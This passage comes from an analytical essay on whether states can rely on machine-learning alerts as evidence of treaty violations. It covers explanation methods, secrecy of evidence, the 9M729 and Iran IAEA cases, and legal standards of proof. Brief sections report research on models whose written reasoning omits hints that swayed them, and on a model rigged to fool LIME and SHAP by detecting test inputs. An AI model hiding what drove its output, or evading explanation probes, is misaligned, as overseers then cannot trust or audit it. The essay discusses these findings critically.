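A saliency map colours an image according to how much each part affected the score. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. For a clip from the pond, the map might highlight the crane or the time stamp in the corner. The accused state could use a highlighted time stamp to challenge the finding, because it would suggest that the score depended partly on something irrelevant to the allegation.

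*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps by replacing a trained network's learned numbers with random ones. The network could then no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Maps from some methods did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same. They looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges of objects in the image.

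Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a seismic model uses only a wave ratio and the time of day:

| Information given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Time of day only | 20 |
| Wave ratio only | 50 |
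| Both | 90 |

Adding the wave ratio raises the score by 40 if it comes first and by 70 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 55. Adding the time of day raises the score by 10 if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, so its attribution is 25. The two attributions add up to the whole rise from 10 to 90.

Without the time of day, the score would drop by 40, from 90 to 50, rather than by the 25 that the attribution suggests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves much more generally that, for rich classes of models such as neural networks, common attribution methods, including Shapley values, can do no better than guessing at predicting how the output responds to a changed input. An accused state usually wants to know how the output would respond, for example whether the model would still have classified the event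 as an explosion if it had happened at night.

An accuser could also rig the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that predicted reoffending from a defendant's race. LIME and SHAP are attribution methods that test a model on artificially altered inputs. The researchers' model detected those inputs and switched to a rule that ignored race, so the explanations often attributed its predictions to an irrelevant feature. A state that receives only the accuser's explanation has no protection against this.

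A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the result, such as "the score would have been 78 instead of 84 if the crane had moved for three minutes less". Anyone with the model can check such a statement by running the model on the changed input. But many changes may have the same effect, and the accuser can choose which one to report.

Example-based explanations show the training cases that most resemble the disputed one or most influenced the result. They could reveal, for example, that all the "explosions" in a model's training data were quarry blasts in Nevada. The most influential cases are hard to find in large networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that a standard technique for estimating influence was often inaccurate in deep networks, and that its accuracy depended on details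 of how the networks were trained.

The alternative is a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. She recommends using interpretable models from the start and disputes that they are generally less accurate. Tibi's method for North Korea comes close to this, because a seismologist with the two wave ratios and the published boundary can repeat the classification. Simple methods can be less accurate, though. At the Kiruna mine, neural networks separated blasts from earthquakes better than the simple wave ratio did.

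### Reasons written by language models

Language models present a newer difficulty, because they can produce a fluent written argument for any conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an accuser would have to test the one it used.

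An analyst's prompt can easily contain a hint of this kind. If it reads "assess whether this shipment supports the enrichment programme", the model may give the answer the wording suggests and cite only the shipping record to justify it.

Researchers can also trace a model's internal computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had found the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The tracing was therefore more informative than the model's own account, but the paper reports satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried. The method is promising for research, but it is far too unreliable for anyone to guarantee an accused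 government such an explanation.

### Explaining an output is different from showing that it is true

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a finding even when the inference is bad. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed to diagnose COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Explanation methods showed that the networks relied partly on features such as text markers at the edge of the image, which happened to differ between the sources of the positive and negative images. The networks were less accurate on images from other hospitals.

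The explanations were valuable here because they exposed an error. Even if they had highlighted the lungs, the diagnosis could have been wrong. Explanations are therefore more useful to the accused than to the accuser. An accused state can seriously weaken an alert by showing that the map highlights a time stamp. The accuser gains less from a map that highlights a fuel cask, because it shows only that the model responded to the cask, not that anyone was diverting fuel.

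Some writers conclude that validation matters more than explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody understood how it worked. Good trials were enough to justify using it. By the same reasoning, a monitoring model that had proved reliable in thousands of relevant cases would deserve some trust even if nobody could explain how it worked. An explanation, however elegant, would justify very little trust in a model with no test record.

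This argument is persuasive for medicine, where researchers can count how many patients recover, but nobody has run an equivalent trial for secret treaty violations. An error rate also describes a whole class of cases, and the accused state wants to discuss a single case. A government can answer "your crane moved a cask on 4 March" by producing a work order, but it cannot answer "our system is right 97 per cent of the time".

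Criminal courts have faced a similar conflict over software that interprets mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine the source code of one such program, TrueAllele, under an order protecting the developer's secrets. The developer had pointed to validation studies, but the court wanted the defence to have the chance to test the program's reliability independently. The ruling suggests that published error rates do not remove the need for access to the code, especially when the party relying on the software also vouches for it.

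However, reasons that others can check may also come from outside the model. If software had picked out the photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar, nobody would have needed to know why, because anyone could see the radar and look up its location. Explanations and error rates become critical when people cannot see the violation, as with a faint signal that only a neural network classifies as an explosion. The measured error rate then determines how strong the result is as evidence. An explanation cannot substitute for that rate, though it may show that the rate does not apply.

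### Why accusers keep their evidence secret

Governments often have good reasons for refusing these demands. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) studies states that want to expose another country's violation but fear revealing how they learned of it. Disclosure might get an informant killed, or lead the violator to start hiding its work from a particular satellite.

Showing evidence to an accused state can help it hide later activity. In 1995 American officials confronted the Indian government with satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test, and India did not go ahead. Before India's tests of May 1998, crews did much of their work at night and under cover, and US intelligence failed to give warning. India had other ways of learning about satellites, but the 1995 disclosure probably helped it avoid detection.

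Carnegie and Carson's proposed solution is an international body that can receive secrets, act on them and keep them from spreading. They found that after the IAEA improved its ability to handle intelligence in the 1990s, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. They acknowledge that governments with good intelligence gain influence over the agency by choosing what to share. An accused state would add that the arrangement helps the agency, but not the accused, see the evidence.

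In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson explain that a government may also keep quiet about a violation to protect the treaty. If it reveals that cheating is common, other states may lose confidence in the rules and start cheating too.

A satellite photograph reveals roughly how sharp the camera is, but a copy of a machine-learning model lets a cheater try thousands of disguises in private and pick one that scores below the threshold. Partial disclosure can be nearly as bad. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, one basic saliency map reveals every weight. A cheater could learn from the counterfactual about the crane to finish three minutes sooner.

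Monitors can most easily justify keeping secret the parts of a model that would help someone evade it. The error rates, the number of sites searched and the date on which the monitors set the threshold would give a cheater little help, so secrecy about them is much harder to justify.

### The missile Washington would not describe

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows how long an accuser can withhold the details of its charge. The 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States raised a suspected violation with Russia privately in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. The public report said Russia had broken the treaty with a cruise missile, but did not name the missile or describe its tests. American officials first used the missile's Russian designation in public in late 2017.

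The United States told Russia much more in private. According to the State Department, this included the names of companies involved in making the 9M729 missile, its test history and the coordinates of some tests. Russia kept denying the charge and complaining that it had seen no proof. It eventually acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal.

On 30 November 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, finally explained the reasoning. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia, Coats said, had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look permissible by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

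Outsiders could now follow the argument but still could not check it, because the United States did not release its tracking data. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, and argued with some justification that nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its container.

Allied governments had access to more intelligence than the public did. In July 2018 NATO said that, without a credible answer from Russia, the most plausible assessment was that Russia was in violation. That December, its foreign ministers said so without qualification. The Dutch government said that its own information supported the conclusion. As Carnegie and Carson would expect, private sharing persuaded the governments that received the intelligence, while a sceptical public had to rely on those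 governments' statements.

The missile's use in war has since lent support to the charge. In October 2025 Reuters reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August. A Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is a party to that war, but if that distance is even roughly right, Russia's stated maximum range was false.

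Earlier disclosure probably would not have saved the treaty, since Moscow already knew how far its missile could fly, but it might have persuaded other countries sooner. Coats gave a short account of launchers and distances without publishing any tracking data. An accuser whose case consisted of a network's high score for the flights could not have given such an account.

### What Iran asked to see

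The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 led to a public argument about software, but Iran's objections at the time concerned other evidence. In its reply to the report behind the finding, contained in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran questioned the authenticity of photographs of alleged neutron detectors. It complained that the agency had used a single poor satellite image to conclude that containers had gone from the Varamin site to Turquzabad. It also objected strongly to information from Israel, which it called an enemy that had sabotaged its facilities and murdered its scientists.

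Several of Iran's complaints were about a lack of disclosure. Iran said the agency had never asked it about cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, at Varamin. It also said it had received no information about a supposed match between uranium particles at Turquzabad and at a laboratory in Tehran. And if the agency had photographs of Turquzabad from before the site became public, Iran wanted to know why the agency had not shown them to it.

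The IAEA, however, stated in a report from earlier in 2025 that it had given Iran the detailed information on which it based its questions. Iran denies this in its reply. Outsiders cannot determine which account is correct without seeing the correspondence.

Some of the assessments were new. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, list among them the conclusion that four suspect sites and some missing uranium were directly connected. They favoured sending Iran's case to the Security Council, so they had no reason to help Iran by exaggerating what was new. Iran had 12 days to answer the new claims between the agency's report on 31 May and the Board's vote on 12 June. But it had had since 2019 to answer the older questions, on which the finding mainly rests.

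The case also shows why the agency might hesitate to disclose more. Albright and colleagues report that the agency had obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers and clean up the sites.

### The stated grounds of the June 2025 finding

The Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN News (2025). The IAEA text cites the director general's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It notes that some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was still unaccounted for. It accuses Iran of cleaning up locations before inspectors could examine them and refusing to provide early design information about new nuclear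 facilities.

The formal breach was Iran's failure to cooperate over these matters. The safeguards agreements do not define noncompliance, as Alvira (2026) explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*. This gives the Board flexibility, but it also makes it easier to mistake a finding of noncompliance for proof of a secret weapons programme.

### The claim that Palantir's software drove the finding

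A week after Israel's attack, the former British intelligence officer Alastair Crooke argued that the finding came from an algorithm. *The Key Nuclear Allegation That Started the Iran-Israeli War* (Crooke, 2025) describes MOSAIC as an AI system made by Palantir that infers "hostile intent" from indirect signs. Crooke relies largely on a post by the blog DD Geopolitics, which says the system shaped the agency's report by flagging anomalies at the Fordow enrichment plant and at Lavisan-Shian.

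The public record supports a much more modest description of MOSAIC, the IAEA's name for the modernisation of its safeguards computer systems. The project began in 2015, cost €41 million and employed 150 in-house professionals, according to the IAEA (2018). *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, by Abazi and Coyne (2018), who worked at the agency, describes a move from a 20-year-old mainframe to a set of custom-built applications. Staff also use the system for routine work. They prepared an edition of the annual safeguards report with it, according to the IAEA's *IT Upgrades Strengthen Nuclear Safeguards Worldwide*.

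A Palantir tool seems to be an important part of MOSAIC. The 2018 Bloomberg article quoted in Klarenberg's ScheerPost commentary describes a tool within the platform that turns databases into maps of links between people, places and material, though Klarenberg calls all of MOSAIC a Palantir creation. By his account, the article also reports that the software helped the agency plan and justify at least 60 unscheduled inspections.

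A British verification consultant makes a more serious criticism in that article than the claim about hostile intent. The consultant warned that if you enter a false assumption without marking it as uncertain, you will "end up convincing yourself that shadows are real". This could happen with any tool that links records. If one forged document connects a company to a weapons scientist, the tool may make every later purchase by that company look suspicious.

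Crooke's account also has weaknesses that readers can check. The blog post he quotes dates the Board's vote to 6 June, six days too early. The resolution does not mention Fordow. Lavisan-Shian came under suspicion more than a decade before MOSAIC existed. Albright and colleagues recount that their institute published satellite images of the site's demolition and that the agency used them to request access, which it received in June 2004.

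The particles are even harder to attribute to an algorithm. The IAEA reports finding man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad, which its inspectors visited in 2019, and at Varamin and "Marivan", which they visited in 2020. Software may have helped to choose the sites, but it could not have put uranium there. Iran's reply of 3 June blamed sabotage rather than software.

Grossi made his denial about a "mysterious AI platform" at the UN on 29 October 2025. According to Citizen Portal's machine-generated summary, he added that AI helps the agency filter and order scientific publications and other open sources. UNifeed's published excerpts omit this answer, so his exact wording is somewhat uncertain. But he took the same position a week later on the television channel France 24. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025) quotes him as saying, "our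 findings are made by human inspectors, not machines".

Grossi's answer is compatible with the evidence about automation bias, because inspectors can draw every conclusion themselves and still be influenced by the order in which software presents the documents. No public evidence shows whether this happened in Iran's case. The accusation that an algorithm produced the finding is unproven, and the documented grounds for the finding make it unlikely.

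The agency could narrow the dispute without exposing a source. It could state whether each main piece of evidence came from an inspection, a member state, a commercial satellite or an open-source search, and whether software ranked or linked it. Critics now have to guess, and a denial from the agency's head is unlikely to persuade a government that already considers him biased.

### Test sets that both sides help to build

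States could agree on a test of the model before any dispute begins. Each would contribute compliant cases from its own territory, along with staged violations, and a neutral laboratory would keep the correct answers secret. Suspicious governments would have a reason to submit disguised violations, while those that feared false accusations would submit compliant sites that look like violations. The test should therefore be harder, and more informative, than one that the model's developers put together.

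The OPCW already runs similar tests for laboratories that want to analyse its samples. They must regularly identify chemicals that the organisers have added to test samples, and to remain eligible they need at least two A grades and one B in three successive tests. A comparable test for models could use new cases each year, so that developers could not train on the answers. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a similar cooperative test in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, with one nuclear explosion in each country.

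A shared test set needs thousands of independent compliant cases to show that a model's false-positive rate is very low, and a state planning to cheat will not contribute its best method of concealment. The neutral laboratory should also publish only overall results, because revealing which disguises fooled the model would show future violators how to evade it.

### Models sealed in advance

An accuser could try many models or thresholds and report only the one that flagged its rival. If 20 models each have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given compliant site is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

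Sealing the model before monitoring begins prevents the accuser from changing it unnoticed. The monitors put the model, the threshold and the processing steps into one file and run it through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. They then give this string to the other parties. The string does not reveal the model, but changing a single number in the file would produce a different string. If a dispute arises, a trusted laboratory can confirm that the accuser used the sealed version.

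The monitors would have to seal every update and keep every old version. NET-VISA, which re-estimated many of its statistics weekly, would have needed about 52 seals a year. The monitors would also have to declare how many models they had sealed, since otherwise they could seal 20 models and later open only the one that suited them.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An accuser could use one to prove that its sealed model gives a particular score to a particular image without disclosing the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof would rule out an invented score, but it would not establish that the image is genuine or that the model is reliable.

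### Reruns by a trusted third party

A neutral laboratory could receive the sealed model and the raw data, check both and repeat the analysis. It could then run tests that the accused state requested, such as scoring images of the same site from other days or of 40 plants of the same design. The accused state would receive the results but not the model. The laboratory would have to limit the number of requests, because a state that could submit thousands of altered images might learn how to stay below the threshold.

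This is close to what the New Jersey court ordered, with a laboratory in place of the defence's experts. But a court can punish anyone who leaks a company's code, and no one has that power over governments. It would also be difficult to find a laboratory that both sides trust. Iran, for example, accuses the IAEA of serving its enemies, while the agency says Iran obtained confidential IAEA files. A panel with members chosen by each side might be more acceptable than any existing institution.

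A rerun catches fabricated scores, processing mistakes and results that depend on trivial details, but not errors built into the model, because the model will repeat them. In the yellow rain dispute, other laboratories discovered the problem by analysing the samples with their own equipment. The panel could do the equivalent by giving the raw data to a second team that uses a different method and has not seen the score.

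### Evidence that can be made public

An accuser can often avoid having to disclose its model by treating the model's alert as a tip. If a secret model marks a building, the accuser can buy a commercial satellite image of it, ask for an inspection or look for published records. The public charge then rests on evidence that the accused state and everyone else can examine. The IAEA's uranium particles are evidence of this kind, regardless of why the agency visited the sites where it found them.

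An accuser can rely on new evidence in place of the alert only if that evidence is strong enough on its own. Public evidence can still be ambiguous, as the photographs of trucks at Taji were. Some violations may also leave nothing that an accuser can publish, especially a small underground explosion in a country that refuses inspections.

The accused state should still learn how the search began. American defence lawyers have long objected to "parallel construction", in which investigators act on a secret tip and then present the case as if it had started elsewhere. In a treaty dispute, the main danger is that the accuser conceals how many places it searched. If its model had marked 500 buildings, the accuser would probably find a suspicious truck near one of them by chance. It could disclose the number 500 without revealing how the model works.

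## How certain must an accuser be?

After a government has disclosed its evidence and had a neutral laboratory check it, it must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a public accusation. That depends on how probable a violation is, and on how much harm would come from accusing a compliant state or failing to accuse a violator.

### Weighing a false charge against silence

Let F be the cost of a false charge and M the cost of staying silent about a real violation. If p is the probability of a violation, accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice when

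p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a false charge does nine times as much harm as silence about a real violation, an accuser should be at least 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 90 per cent, certain. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. The American law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to criminal trials in 1968. Two centuries earlier, the English jurist William Blackstone had written that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is about 91 per cent.

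A mistaken private question does much less harm than a mistaken public charge, so an accuser needs less certainty to ask a question. The table gives invented values for the harm of taking each of three steps by mistake. In this example, failing to act on a real violation does 100 units of harm at each step, and 2 of 2,000 sites are in violation, as in the earlier examples.

| Step | Cost if the state is innocent | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
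|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 1% | 10 |
| Inspection request | 25 | 20% | 250 |
| Public charge | 900 | 90% | 9,000 |

One alert from the photo model has a likelihood ratio of 95, enough for a private question. If an analyst who has not seen the score also judges the site to be in violation, the combined ratio is 855, enough to request an inspection. Alerts from two models with independent errors have a combined ratio of 9,025, barely enough for a public charge. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the combined ratio is about 180, too low even for an inspection request.

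M, the harm from silence, also depends on the alternatives to a public charge. While a private inquiry is making progress, public silence may cause only some delay. If that halves M to 50, the threshold for a public charge rises to about 95 per cent. If a state might finish a bomb within weeks and M is 900, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

Accusers estimate these harms themselves, and a government that wants a confrontation may ignore the harm to its rival. Courts and treaty bodies limit this freedom by setting standards of proof, though they rarely express them as percentages.

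### What the International Court of Justice demands

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, has long ruled on how one government must prove a charge against another. Arms control cases seldom reach it. The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, for example, allow referral to the Court only by mutual consent.

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence would be. The Court gave special weight to "a series of facts linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion". Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and experts who visited the coast concluded that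 lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court found that Albania must have known of the danger and should have warned ships.

Britain also alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. Part of the evidence was a witness's hearsay, and the Court held that such a grave charge required more certainty.

A machine-learning alert could be one fact in a series like the one against Albania, provided the other facts do not share its errors.

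The *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003 shows that evidence can point to a culprit and still be insufficient. In 1987 a missile hit a US-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. The United States claimed self-defence, so it had to prove that Iran had fired the missile. The Court found the American satellite images too unclear. It also gave little weight to published reports blaming Iran, because it could not tell what original evidence they relied on.

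The Court had to decide only whether the United States had proved its case against Iran, so it did not rule on whether Iran or Iraq, then at war with each other, was the more likely culprit. The Court took the same approach to a mine that damaged an American warship in 1988. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines, evidence the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

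A typical classifier picks the most likely category from a fixed list. The Court found that kind of comparison insufficient, which is a serious problem for an accuser that relies on a classifier.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the International Court of Justice had not made clear what standard of proof it was applying. Its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia was more explicit. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of "exceptional gravity", and a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide. Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the evidence of genocide in Bosnia met the standard only for the massacre at Srebrenica.

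The ICJ reaffirmed this standard in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). On 19 November it found, by 9 votes to 6, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic explains that the majority kept the Court's earlier test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from circumstantial evidence. The dissenters thought the evidence failed this strict test even if every fact in it was true, and accused the majority of being more flexible about evidence than the Court had been before.

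The Court also had to weigh findings that UN investigators had made under other standards of proof. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the Court used a fact-finding mission's findings with some caution because the mission had required only "reasonable grounds to believe", though it considered the mission's methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to the reports of a second body, which had collected evidence with proof beyond reasonable doubt in mind. Myanmar had argued that "no reliance can be placed" on the mission's findings, according to the legal blog Opinio Juris (2026).

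A court might be similarly cautious about a treaty body's report that relied on machine learning. It would need to know what standard the investigators used and how much of their conclusion depended on the model.

Klamberg (2026) argues in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes the alleged one. An accuser could test an alert the same way. If a fuel cask moved at night, for instance, a pump failure might explain the timing without ruling out a diversion.

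It is unclear whether the Court would regard a secret nuclear test as a charge of exceptional gravity. Milanovic believes the highest standard would also apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity, but cheating on a treaty is a different kind of wrong. An accusation of failing to declare a building would presumably require less certainty. The photo model's alert, with a 9 per cent chance of a violation, would fall far short in either case.

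### Reasonable grounds in chemical weapons cases

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, also uses the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe". Under UN guidance for human rights inquiries, this standard is met when the information would satisfy an ordinarily prudent observer, with a reasonable degree of certainty, that an event took place. A criminal court needs more than this to convict, and the team says it is not a judicial or quasi-judicial body.

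In January 2023 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people whom the team had identified by name. It assessed 70 environmental and medical samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images, and computer models of how the cylinders fell and the gas spread. It also investigated scenarios suggested by Syria and other governments, but found no concrete information to support them.

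Investigators could use a machine-learning finding in the same way as those computer models. If a classifier identified a helicopter by its sound in a video, for example, they could compare the result with witness statements and flight records. Such a finding could help establish reasonable grounds even if it could never do so alone. A prudent observer would want to know how often the classifier mistakes one aircraft for another, which investigators can measure with ordinary recordings.

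The convention requires much less for an inspection. A state that requests a challenge inspection must supply the information behind its concern, and the Executive Council can block only requests it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. An alert that an analyst has checked and cannot explain would arguably be enough to support a request.

The test-ban treaty discourages governments from demanding an inspection after every alert. Once it is in force, if a state submits a frivolous or abusive request, the Council could make it pay for the preparations and could suspend its right to request inspections. An accuser would have to include these penalties in F.

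### When the IAEA cannot verify

The IAEA's Board of Governors can act against a state without finding that it diverted nuclear material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that the state has kept its safeguarded nuclear material out of weapons. The Board relied on this clause against North Korea in April 1993 and cited the same inability to verify in its June 2025 finding on Iran.

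The clause makes sense because the state controls the sites and records that could answer the agency's questions. If the Board had to prove diversion, a state could avoid a finding against it by denying inspectors access. But even a compliant state would find it hard to prove that no diversion occurred, so the Board must consider how much assurance earlier inspections have provided.

Machine learning could make this clause dangerous for compliant states. The photo model would flag about 227 compliant sites in a year of monthly checks. If the operators of one in ten of these sites had lost the relevant records, and the Board treated every unexplained alert as an inability to verify, it could refer about 23 compliant sites to the Security Council that year.

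A machine-learning alert is a better reason to ask for access than to accuse a state of noncompliance. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that most states have accepted, allows inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to visit certain places to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a state's declarations. The agency normally has to give the state a chance to explain first. If the visit reveals missing uranium, or the state unlawfully blocks the visit, the IAEA Board of Governors has a much firmer basis for saying that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

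A model that misses violations creates another risk. If the agency relied on software of unknown sensitivity to review its camera footage, the Board might conclude that the agency could not verify non-diversion, even if the state had cooperated fully. If the agency kept the footage, inspectors could at least review it again.

### How American reports separate concerns from violations

US law requires the State Department's annual compliance report to identify every compliance question, in unclassified form as far as possible, but sets no standard of proof. The report therefore covers suspicions as well as established breaches, and readers have to tell them apart by its wording.

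The wording of an accusation can change as evidence accumulates. In January 1984 the Reagan administration wrote that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. In 2020 the State Department wrote that activities at China's Lop Nur site "raise concerns" about whether China was meeting a "zero yield" standard. It first alleged a particular test in 2026.

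American intelligence agencies have a more precise vocabulary. Under analytic standards issued in 2015, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. If a compliance report used the words in this sense, a "likely" violation would not meet a 90 per cent threshold. Analysts also state their confidence in a judgment separately from its probability. They could write that a violation was likely but that they had low confidence in this judgment because nobody had tested the model in that country.

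The State Department's January 2023 report on New START is a good example of careful wording. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and Russia had refused to allow inspections. The department drew three separate conclusions:

- Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections.
- The United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022. This was a serious concern but "not a determination of noncompliance".
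- Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year.

A machine-learning finding with little other support could justify only something like the second conclusion. Even that may be too much for a public report, because a government that the United States names as a concern suffers some of the harm a charge would cause.

### Does a refusal count as evidence?

One argument for counting a refusal as evidence is that a compliant state has good reason to open a building if doing so could clear it, while a violator has good reason not to. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court recognised that a state's control of its own territory can leave others without direct proof. If refusals never counted, violators would always benefit from concealment. Opinio Juris therefore argued, before the Myanmar judgment, that the Court should include inferences from obstruction in its overall assessment of the evidence.

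According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, an accused state bears no burden of proof before the International Court of Justice, and the Court need not accept a claim just because that state produced no evidence. Compliant states also have secrets to protect. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying. A country that knows of these reports may keep inspectors out of a military base to prevent spying, even if it is complying with the treaty.

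Iraq also shows how an inference from obstruction can be wrong. Its government repeatedly obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, and many foreign officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles and reported that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran uncertain about whether Iraq had any. North Korea's refusal in 1993, by contrast, did hide evidence that its declaration was false.

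Bayes' rule can account for both arguments. A refusal's value as evidence depends on how much more often violators refuse such requests than compliant states do. The table assumes that violators refuse 90 per cent of the time and that the request followed one alert from the photo model.

| How often compliant states refuse | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability of a violation after the alert and refusal |
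|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 9% |
| 30% | 3 | 22% |
| 5% | 18 | 63% |

The first row might describe a missile base that no government would open, and the last row might describe a civilian plant that inspectors visit regularly. In the second and third rows, the refusal justifies pressing for an inspection, but the probability does not reach the 90 per cent needed for a public charge in any row. These refusal rates are invented. Monitors could estimate real rates for routine visits from their own records, but demands to enter secret military sites are too rare to provide a reliable estimate.

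How much a refusal of access proves also depends on what the accuser offered. Under the chemical convention, a state that limits inspectors' access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in some other way. The state might, for example, cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors enter rooms chosen at random. A compliant state with secrets can usually accept some such arrangement, so rejecting every alternative is stronger evidence of noncompliance than refusing full access. An accuser that demands unlimited access and rejects every compromise learns very little from a refusal.

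The accuser must also establish that a refusal took place. One of the State Department's concerns in its 2020 report was that China had often blocked data from monitoring stations on its territory. A CTBTO spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal* that data from the five stations had arrived without interruption since August 2019.

The ICJ has been cautious about drawing inferences against a state that withholds evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what the actual events suggested. In the Bosnia case, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. The Court did not order Serbia to supply the full text and drew no explicit inference against it. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised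 this decision in a dissent.

In 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence, and it later found that Myanmar had breached the order, according to *ICJ*, a case summary by UN investigators at the IIMM. Destroying evidence is usually more suspicious than withholding it, because a government that only wants to keep a secret can withhold the records without destroying them.

If a treaty gives inspectors a right of access and a state refuses them entry, the accuser can charge it with unlawfully refusing the inspection, as the United States did over New START, without inferring anything about hidden weapons. That charge is easy to prove, and it remains true even if the alert that prompted the request was false. However, the treaty must recognise the accuser's grounds for the request. Otherwise, a state could set a model's alert threshold low, demand access to hundreds of sites and report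 each refusal as a violation.

### Machine output in American courts

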